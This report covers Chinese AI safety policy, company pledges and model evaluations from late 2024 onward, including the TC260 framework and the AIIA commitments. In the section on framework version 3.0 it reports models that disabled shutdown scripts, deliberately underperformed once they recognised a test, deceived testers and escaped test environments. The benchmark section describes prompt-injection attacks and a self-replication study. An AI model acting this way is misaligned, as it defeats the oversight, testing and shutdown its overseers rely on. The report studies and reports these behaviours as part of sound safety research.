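# AI safety in China, October to December 2024: company commitments, model evaluations and international statements

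## Official documents: China's AI safety institutions and the TC260 framework

Between October and December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies signed the same safety commitments, and Chinese institutes and universities published safety tests of AI models. In the same period, the presidents of China and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A few months earlier, the Communist Party had made AI safety a national priority, and a state standards committee had issued the country's first general framework for AI risks.

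### Who makes AI policy

In *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulation to voluntary measures. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that focuses on AI safety and governance and publishes English-language newsletters on the field.

At the top, the Party leadership sets aims in broad terms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes the binding rules for AI services that the public can use. Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works closely with the regulator. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology separately oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a prolific think tank. CAICT leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body behind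 the company commitments of December 2024. Neither CAICT nor AIIA is a regulator.

In 2024 China had no national AI safety institute like those of Britain and the United States. The city governments of Shanghai and Beijing set up smaller bodies in July and September, but Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), found no further news of the Shanghai one. In February 2025 a group of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association claimed government backing, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it and that its capacity to test models was unclear.

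The word *anquan* (安全), which these bodies use in their documents, means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who writes about AI *anquan* may be referring to a model that escapes human control, a leak of personal data or a politically unwelcome answer. TC260's own English version of its 2024 document is titled "AI Safety Governance Framework", while *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, which the law firm Haynes Boone wrote for its clients, uses "security" for the same text. The word "safety" in the English version of a Chinese document is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the writers were thinking of the most capable models.

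In July 2024, the Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee, a meeting held about twice a decade to set domestic goals, called for new oversight systems to "ensure the safety of AI". The official translation drew attention because it used "safety" where some earlier documents had "security". The Party listed the item alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, all matters of national and public safety, which is more telling than the translation. A Party study guide added that safety must not be sacrificed for development.

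The plenum left the agencies to decide what "oversight systems" would contain. In August, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, Zhuang Rongwen, gave his interpretation in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. He promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. His examples of misuse were leaks of personal information, fake content and intellectual property violations. None of these is a frontier risk, meaning a severe risk from the most capable models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, or loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system).

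The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law as "under preparation" in May 2024, but by March 2025 the legislature promised only more research. Lawmakers later revised the Cybersecurity Law, adding AI provisions that created no new binding duties for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* described the revision as typical of a strategy of amending existing laws instead of passing a separate AI act.

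### The registration test

Registration was the binding check that a public chatbot or image generator had to pass in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies introduced it in July 2023 in interim rules for generative AI services. Developers registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302.

Registration is stricter than the word implies, and Concordia AI compares it to licensing. The developer first runs a safety assessment, testing the model with questions from a bank that covers the risks TC260 set out in a February 2024 technical document. The developer must also give regulators access to the model before release so that they can verify its performance themselves. The provincial and national cyberspace offices must then both approve.

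TC260's technical document concentrates on content that violates "core socialist values", on discrimination and on commercial violations. It mentions deception, self-replication and misuse in cyber attacks only as "long-term risks". This suggests that a model could pass the test questions without anyone having measured whether it helps a novice make a pathogen or resists shutdown.

Registration is therefore fairly good evidence of state capacity but not of frontier safety. The regulator already examines models before release, so it could add questions about weapons or autonomy by changing a technical document, without building a new licensing system. Nothing in the public record of 2024 shows that it did.

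### The framework of September 2024

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, at an event of the Cyberspace Administration's annual cybersecurity week. The framework is guidance, without the force of a regulation or even a formal standard. It separates "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, from risks "in applications", which come from its use. The inherent risks are grouped into models and algorithms (opaque reasoning, bias, false output), data (illegal collection, poisoned training sets) and AI systems (backdoors, insecure computing facilities, disrupted chip supply). The application risks are grouped into cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics.

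Frontier risks appear in three of these four. The cyberspace risks include the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, write malicious code and automate attacks. The real-world risks include AI greatly lowering the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control is the last risk listed, under ethics. TC260 describes AI that may, in the future, acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

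The TC260 framework's list of risks was frank for a government-backed committee in 2024, but its measures fall short of the risks it lists. A table at the end pairs every risk with its technical countermeasures, so readers can easily check the gap.

The table lists only one technical measure against the use of AI in cyber attacks, a mechanism that protects the model from interference and tampering while it runs. This does not stop attackers from using an intact model to break into someone else's network.

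There is also one technical measure against loss of control. AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. These could help a power company switch off a faulty system, but the measure does not cover developers whose models misbehave in training or testing, where a dangerous capability would presumably appear first.

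The TC260 framework is stronger on weapons, where it includes countermeasures that a developer could act on. TC260 asks providers to remove features that users might abuse and to trace the end use of their systems. In the section on data, it also asks developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets.

Some of the general provisions might also help. TC260 proposes that the authorities register systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, though it gives no figure. It calls for research on explainability and for sharing information about incidents, and advises developers to test their models regularly and write detailed reports. But it does not specifically tell them to test for dangerous capabilities, and it sets no risk threshold at which a developer must act, for example by withholding a model.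 Concordia AI, generally a sympathetic reader, similarly concluded in autumn 2024 that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at the frontier risks on the list.

Chinese specialists nevertheless took those entries seriously. Four commentaries appeared in *China Information Security*, a journal under a state cybersecurity body. A researcher from that body highlighted the provisions on loss of human control. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the Venice statement, which Chinese and Western scientists had signed days before the framework came out. The commentary from the China Electronics Standardization Institute was the most practical and treated new standards as the way to implement the framework.

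### From framework to standards

Standards work started quickly along both institutional lines. In December 2024 the industry ministry set up its own committee for AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance. The committee's draft plan of March 2025 included standards on interpretability, risk classification and the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), to be completed in two to three years.

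CAICT published three reports in December 2024, on AI development, governance and risk governance. According to Concordia AI, they discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a September report by CAICT and Alibaba Cloud had begun to address. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a plan of action for industry, lists the 2024 governance and risk governance reports among its foundations.

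CAICT did not treat every risk it discussed as urgent. In a later report, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots a medium priority. It rated loss of control "medium-low" because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it recommended long-term monitoring.

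TC260 followed in January 2025 with a draft map of 24 existing and future AI safety standards. Some standards on misuse in cyber attacks were already approved or in development. For loss of control, TC260 had only plans, including a proposed guide to building "safety guardrails", and Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. The map had still not been updated in early 2026, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* named the release of a new version by TC260's working group WG9 as a sign to watch for.

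TC260's September 2025 guidelines on emergency response explain how to classify and grade AI incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks. Its 90-page report on agents, covered in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would be relevant to loss of control if developers adopted them.

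### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 has revised the framework every September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly revision as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence through TC260 now that it has grown cautious about new binding rules.

TC260 published version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025, keeping the structure of the first version. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the main changes are a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. TC260 also added a class of "derivative" risks, which arise from AI's effects on society, and a set of principles for trustworthy AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern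 about the frontier risks of loss of control and abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

The larger change came with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control as a future possibility and listed it under ethics. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control one of five governing principles, as version 2.0 did, and lists misbehaviour by models as a current risk inherent in the technology. TC260 warns that models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people who test them, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that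 disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real external systems to raise their scores.

The treatment of cyber attacks changed in a similar way. The 2024 text described a human attacker using an AI tool. Version 3.0 keeps that scenario and adds one in which an agent pursuing a legitimate goal decides on its own to attack and does so. TC260 also says in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, so the speed and direction of its development might escape human foresight and control. The general principles now include research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

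In version 3.0, TC260 added an appendix on managing the risks of agents and a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new technology under supervision. The framework's measures are now much more extensive than the emergency controls of 2024. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products.

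Three versions of the framework in three years are good evidence of what Chinese officials worry about and how fast those worries have changed, but weaker evidence of a settled policy. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 discussion, thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that the government had not yet made up its mind about it. CAICT's "medium-low" rating for loss of control is consistent with that view, since CAICT gave it in November 2025, after TC260 had already made prevention a governing principle.

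The documents reveal little about practice, and some of the best evidence comes from an official's passing remark in a state media report on version 3.0, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In that report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the institutes that drafted version 3.0, described an assessment system that combines companies' own tests, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed to fill a gap in routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, although TC260 had advised developers two years earlier to test their models regularly.

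## Company pledges: the AIIA commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which include testing before release. CAICT drafted the text and published it through its industry alliance, the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The signatories describe the commitments as self-regulation and their "code of conduct".

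### Who signed

Four of the signatories were young companies known mainly for their large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Six were big technology groups: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm had built their businesses on earlier kinds of AI, such as face and speech recognition. The other three were the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

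Most of China's leading developers signed, but StepFun and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, did not. Moonshot's absence was the more significant. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) named Moonshot and DeepSeek as makers of reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026 but did not name the five new ones.

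### The six commitments

Under the first commitment, each company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialist team and writes down how it will identify and reduce risks, from development to deployment. It also promises "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases and "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese phrase translated as "realistic", which CAICT used again in a 2025 version of the text, is closer to "in line with actual needs". Each company therefore decides what its baselines cover and how strict they are.

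Under the second commitment, specialists red-team each model before its release or update by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. For large models, the companies prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitment does not mention weapons or cyber attacks, so a company could keep it without testing for either.

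The next two commitments concern *anquan* in the sense of security rather than safety. To protect data, companies promise to detect poisoned training material, encrypt the data their services handle and stop models from leaking trade secrets or users' files. To protect infrastructure, they promise to monitor the hardware and software their systems run on, conduct regular penetration tests and prepare a response to incidents. These are the most specific promises in the text, probably because Chinese companies already had years of practice with data and network security.

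The fifth commitment, on transparency, requires companies to disclose their safety measures and to explain a model's capabilities, areas of application and limitations. They must also inform the public of potential risks, though they can do so in a service agreement. They do not promise to publish test results.

The sixth commitment is to frontier safety research, where "frontier" refers more to new applications than to dangerous capabilities. Companies promise to study agents and embodied AI (mostly robots) for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". That last phrase is the closest the commitments come to mentioning loss of control.

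### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, sixteen companies had signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

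The table sets the two texts side by side, with the Seoul paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI models in general | Only the most capable general-purpose models, with a focus on severe risks |
| Risk assessment | In-house team, throughout development and deployment | Throughout the life cycle, including before deployment, with outside evaluators' results as appropriate (I) |
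| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines, left undefined | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples (II) |
| Reducing risk | Written processes and measures | Measures that keep risk within the thresholds (III) |
| If those measures fail | No provision | No development or deployment (IV) |
| Better methods | Research on new applications | Continued investment in assessment, thresholds and safeguards (V) |
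| Responsibility | Safety leader and specialist team | Assigned roles and sufficient resources (VI) |
| Transparency | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks | Public account of implementation, with more detail for governments (VII) |
| Outsiders | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure | Explanation of how outsiders take part, "if at all" (VIII) |
| Data and infrastructure | Two detailed commitments | Mainly the protection of unreleased model weights |
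| Open-source models | "Appropriate" measures | No separate provision |
| Deadline | None | A published safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France |

Singer concluded that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly, because the two share language, some of it identical. He saw this as part of a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort. In 2023, for example, it announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI summit, in Britain.

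He overstated the similarity in one respect. He said both groups of companies promised red-teaming to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul signatories mentioned severe threats. The AIIA signatories promised red-teaming but specified almost nothing about its targets.

The Chinese text is better on open-source models, at least in recognising that they need separate treatment. Chinese developers are especially competitive in this field, and a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. However, the word "appropriate" is weak for a decision that nobody can reverse.

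The most important difference is that the AIIA commitments include no promise to halt. Singer suggested that the government wanted to signal support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies earlier in the decade, and that red lines could have looked too restrictive. CAICT's January 2026 report fits this explanation, since it summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release and omits the thresholds and the promise to halt. However, the same report recommends that developers decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives as an example OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models.

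### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a language model shortly before release and finds that it gives a novice accurate, usable help with making a dangerous pathogen.

If the company has signed only the AIIA commitments, it must follow its own written process for reducing risks and tell the public about potential risks, in the model's documentation or elsewhere. It might train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter and release the model on schedule. If the filter worked badly, the company would have to delay the release only if its own baseline ruled it out, and that baseline could cover only data leaks and illegal content. For an open-source model, the company would have to take "appropriate" measures, although users can often remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

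A company that has signed the Seoul commitments should already have published a threshold for biological risk, with its reasons. It must check whether a model crosses that threshold, apply safeguards and then assess the risk that remains. If the risk is still too high, the company must not release the model. If no safeguard could lower the risk enough, it must also stop developing the model.

The Seoul promise is stronger mainly because the company has to commit before it knows the result, when it has no launch date to protect. But the company still chooses the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. A lenient enough threshold would permit the same release as the AIIA text. And if a company never publishes a threshold, outsiders have no standard to judge it by.

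### How much weight the pledges carry

Singer takes the AIIA commitments seriously because they are backed by the industry ministry, which oversees CAICT. Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely, so a company that ignores a pledge organised by CAICT risks government disapproval as well as embarrassment in front of its competitors.

In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations on AI governance and drew up a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. If the 2024 commitments followed the same pattern, later regulation would build on them.

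The commitments are voluntary and have no deadline, penalty or outside check. Concordia AI reported that CAICT separately asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. CAICT referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI saw the request as a sign of serious intent and called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

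Ministry backing makes it more likely that companies will do what the state wants, which may not include work on frontier risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to national standards for the safety of generative AI. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to those standards, tests whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A signatory could run thousands of such questions before a release and reasonably describe this as safety testing. A year later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own.

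The precedent Singer cited had not been repeated by late 2026, since neither the revised Cybersecurity Law nor version 3.0 of the TC260 framework put new binding duties on developers. This is only modest evidence against him, because the earlier rules took about two years to arrive.

### New signatures and first disclosures

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. On 7 February, just before the summit, MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had signed, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. That brought the total number of signatories to twenty, three of them Chinese, and CAICT still counted twenty in September. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign.

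Companies that joined the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) reported that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before the summit by which the frameworks were due, so little can be concluded from their missing the deadline. Their failure to publish frameworks in the following eight months is harder to excuse.

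The domestic commitments produced more documentation. In July 2025 eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices through a CAICT website. According to CAICT, these covered the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. This was a real result for a pledge without penalties, but a limited one, since the companies disclosed an average of fewer than three practices each for six commitments.

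The examples elsewhere in CAICT's January 2026 report suggest where signatories put their effort. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI security risks. iFlytek audited the code of its training platform and checked its interfaces for ways an attacker could get in. Tencent built a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities in AI software. This work is useful and mostly falls under the commitments on infrastructure and risk management. When CAICT discusses models that deceive their testers or hide their abilities, it describes methods from Western organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research.

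No one had systematically checked the disclosures either. CAICT wrote that industry could in future use regulatory sandboxes and work with third parties to make sure that the disclosures were true and that companies acted on them. It had tested fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of the test results CAICT has reported are anonymous. Readers therefore cannot use most of them to check a particular company's claims.

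### The disputed "second round"

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT led the release of the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Elmgren and colleagues treated it as a second round of commitments and found DeepSeek conspicuously absent. Another reading is that the framework was only AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet, and that DeepSeek had just done its part by disclosing how it was carrying out the first commitments.

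CAICT's announcement, which the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reprinted with the full text, does not fully support either side. The document is worded as a pledge, with seven numbered commitments, the first five almost unchanged from 2024. It lacks the timetable and assigned tasks that a work plan would have. But the research bodies of the China AI Safety and Development Association made the pledge, and the announcement lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence is only weak evidence that the company had lost interest.

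CAICT said it would put the 2025 framework into practice through disclosure and testing with the companies that had already signed. But in January 2026 it still gave a number of signatories only for the 2024 commitments and described the framework as a step towards consensus.

The revised text adds a seventh commitment on international cooperation, public education and training. The sixth is now stronger on misuse, with a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". This is closer to the Seoul signatories' concern with severe risks, although the drafters did not specify the fields or scenarios. They also dropped the 2024 sentence about bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the original's only reference to AI that people cannot control. The revised text still has no risk thresholds and no promise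 to halt.

### What signatories had published by late 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, assessed three of the AIIA signatories: Z.ai, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek. None had published a safety framework. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu, therefore still had no public threshold for its promise to halt two years later. All three companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. However, the reviewers credited Z.ai for its incident-handling arrangements and Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

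Western signatories of the Seoul commitments were not keeping them well either. The French company Mistral had no full framework and came last in the index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published detailed frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors did. The clause on pausing is the clearest difference between the Seoul and AIIA commitments, and the companies that had done most to implement it were retreating from it. All four still published far more about their tests than the Chinese companies did, and scored higher than any of them.

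The research firm SemiAnalysis produced a broader count, which appeared in October 2026. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, but only nine of those results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. Seven of the nine developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun, were among the original AIIA signatories.

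These figures do not prove that companies broke their commitments. They include models from before December 2024, the companies may have tested in private, and the AIIA commitments never required them to publish results. A developer could red-team every model, mention the risks in its service agreement and still be among the 813. The count is better evidence that the transparency commitment requires little. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether most signatories keep their promise to test before release.

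CAICT was one of twenty founding organisations that launched a further pledge, a self-discipline convention on AI agents, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. The founders include Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as Xiaomi, which was not among the seventeen signatories of 2024. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four concern trust, security, internal oversight and user protection. The other four promote the industry through shared infrastructure, compatible systems, wider access and faster adoption of agents in manufacturing and commerce.

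## Tests of models: Chinese safety evaluations in late 2024

When seventeen companies promised to test their models before release, they already had many Chinese safety tests to choose from. Most were benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score and compare models. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) counted over 40 Chinese safety evaluations and found that at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks. The count suggests an active field, but it doesn't measure how often anyone ran the tests or how good they were.

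### Who did the testing

In late 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. China had no national equivalent in 2024, so Guest and Elmgren looked for the closest institutions in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024). They searched English-language reporting, Chinese search engines and government websites for bodies closely linked to the state that did at least one of the institutes' three jobs: technical research (including testing models), standards and cooperation.

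They recommended two organizations for testing. CAICT had evaluated AI products for outside companies since 2018. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that also builds its own models, ran OpenCompass, a widely used platform for ranking models. In June 2024, the laboratory had also published SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

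The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-funded institute, had a testing platform called FlagEval. Its "safety and values" category shows how broad the meaning of *anquan* can be. Testers checked whether a model would write material that could be used in a cyber attack, and whether it would write text that "maliciously slanders the CCP".

None of these institutions could keep a model off the market, as the Cyberspace Administration could through the registration test. But Guest and Elmgren thought the Administration's role as China's main online censor made it an undesirable partner for foreign institutes. Two years later, expertise and authority were still held by different institutions. After the July 2026 World AI Conference, Paul Triolo wrote for the Asia Society that Shanghai AI Laboratory was perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of frontier models. He saw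 little public evidence that it could legally demand early access to other companies' models. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

China was not a member of the international network of safety institutes, whose ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared three months later, brought together eight existing bodies, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Tsinghua University was the contact point. The new city institutes in Beijing and Shanghai were not among the eight.

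Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Several of its members tested models, as they had before it existed, but Singer and colleagues found the nature and quality of that work sometimes unclear.

### The AI Safety Benchmark

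CAICT and AIIA launched their AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. It has a bank of 400,000 questions. In the first round, CAICT tested eight models on 7,343 of these questions, covering 12 categories.

CAICT reported two scores. The responsibility score is the share of answers that are good, and the safety score is the share that are either good or refusals. A model that refused every question would therefore score 100% for safety and 0% for responsibility.

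Neither score reflects how harmful a bad answer could be. Ten insults and ten usable answers about hazardous chemicals would lower the safety score by the same amount. This makes little difference for most content rules, but in tests for frontier risks, one bad answer in ten thousand might be the only result that matters.

The questions cover three domains: content security, data security, and the ethics of science and technology. Concordia AI judged that AIIA's benchmarks dealt mostly with ordinary content concerns but included some frontier topics, such as hazardous chemicals and a model's "anti-humanity" inclinations. Another category is harder to interpret because Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, translates its name as "Appeal for power", while Guest and Elmgren translate it as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "power" and "rights" differ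 by a single character, but a model that seeks power is much closer to loss of control than one that asks for rights. CAICT was testing a model's answers to questions, which are weak evidence of what it would do with tools and a task.

In the fourth quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The multimodal models included DeepSeek-VL-Chat. This time the testers attacked the models, for example with prompt injection, in which someone adds instructions to the input to override the developer's. This was more realistic than asking the questions plainly, because people who want harmful output rarely stop at the first refusal.

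CAICT did not publicly say which companies received which scores. The results could therefore show weaknesses common across the industry, but a hospital could not use them to choose between two models.

Anonymity probably helps CAICT recruit volunteers, because companies that score badly avoid publicity. Guest and Elmgren thought that companies took part in its evaluations largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps to sell a product. But if companies advertise their good results and nobody publishes the bad ones, the public gets too favourable a picture of the results.

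### Academic benchmarks

University researchers named the models they tested in their published evaluations. The largest evaluation of the quarter, *ChineseSafe* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), came from the Southern University of Science and Technology. It uses 205,034 examples collected to match China's rules on internet content. About half are harmless, and the rest range from crime and insults to gambling adverts that swap in similar-sounding characters to get past moderators.

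Political sensitivity is the largest of the ten unsafe categories. One example is the question of whether persistent misconduct among officials means that official corruption is hard to root out.

Zhang and colleagues gave 26 models a sample of the texts and asked them to classify each as safe or unsafe. A DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters was the most accurate, at 76.8%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 73.8%. The weakest models did no better than chance. GPT-4o almost never labeled a safe text unsafe, but it missed just over half of the unsafe texts.

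The researchers then repeated the test, this time using the label the model treated as more probable instead of the answer it wrote. The share of unsafe texts that the DeepSeek model caught fell from 84% to 38%, although the model and the type of question were the same. Small gaps between models on such a table therefore mean very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature both in China and around the world.

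ChineseSafe also tests only recognition. A model may know perfectly well that a text is illegal and still write one like it on request.

*Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge instead. A team from Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University first released the benchmark in December 2024. It has 2,000 short questions with fixed answers, mostly on Chinese law and regulation, discrimination and the theory of safety. Each question also has a multiple-choice version. The researchers left out political and ideological material to avoid controversy, whereas ChineseSafe contains a lot of it.

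Alibaba and CAICT tested 38 models on questions about safety in China, using their own definition of safety. Only three models scored above 60 out of 100. OpenAI's o1-preview, an American model, came first with 73, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-Max and ByteDance's Doubao, both with 63. Alibaba was evaluating its own model, but it published the questions, so others can repeat the test.

The models hardly ever declined to answer, and they expressed high confidence whether they were right or wrong. Asking them to reconsider improved scores by less than five points and often turned correct answers into incorrect ones. Letting them look up information did help, which is useful for companies that want their chatbots to get Chinese law right.

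Tan and colleagues argue that such knowledge matters for safety more broadly, because among seven models they also tested on risky prompts, those with higher scores usually gave safer responses. The sample is small, and more capable models may simply do better on both tests. The link is also unlikely to hold for dangerous capabilities, since a model that knows more chemistry is more useful to poisoners as well as to safety officers.

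Some academic work in the quarter did address frontier risks. SciSafeEval, a benchmark with 31,840 questions, tests whether models refuse harmful requests in scientific fields such as biology and chemistry. Its requests are written in the notations for molecules, proteins and genes as well as in ordinary language. Including the notations matters because developers mostly use ordinary language when they train models to refuse. Concordia AI listed research on the misuse of AI in science among the notable themes of 2024, and called the papers it cited strong examples of international collaboration.

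In December 2024, a Fudan University study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that two openly available models could copy themselves without human help. The models were instructed to do so, in only ten laboratory trials each, so the results are no evidence that they would try it unprompted or succeed elsewhere.

### Content risks and frontier risks

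Most of the questions in Chinese tests in late 2024 were about content. CAICT described a similar focus in a November 2025 report, where, according to Concordia AI's summary, it wrote that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use overlapping methods on different subjects. Foreign testers emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers look more at whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

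This emphasis follows from the incentives, because a developer that fails content tests cannot register its product, whereas in 2024 release did not depend on tests for frontier risks. Content tests are also cheaper, because a fixed question with a known answer is easy to mark. Testing whether a model could carry out a cyber attack requires a realistic network for it to attack and specialists to interpret the result.

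However, tests for the two kinds of risk share some methods. A team that has learned to break a model's refusals on pornography can use the same techniques on questions about weapons, and CAICT practised breaking refusals with its attack prompts in late 2024. In December, AIIA and CAICT were also planning norms for assessing the safety of AI agents, after workshops on topics such as cyber attacks by agents.

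### Lapsed updates and a correction

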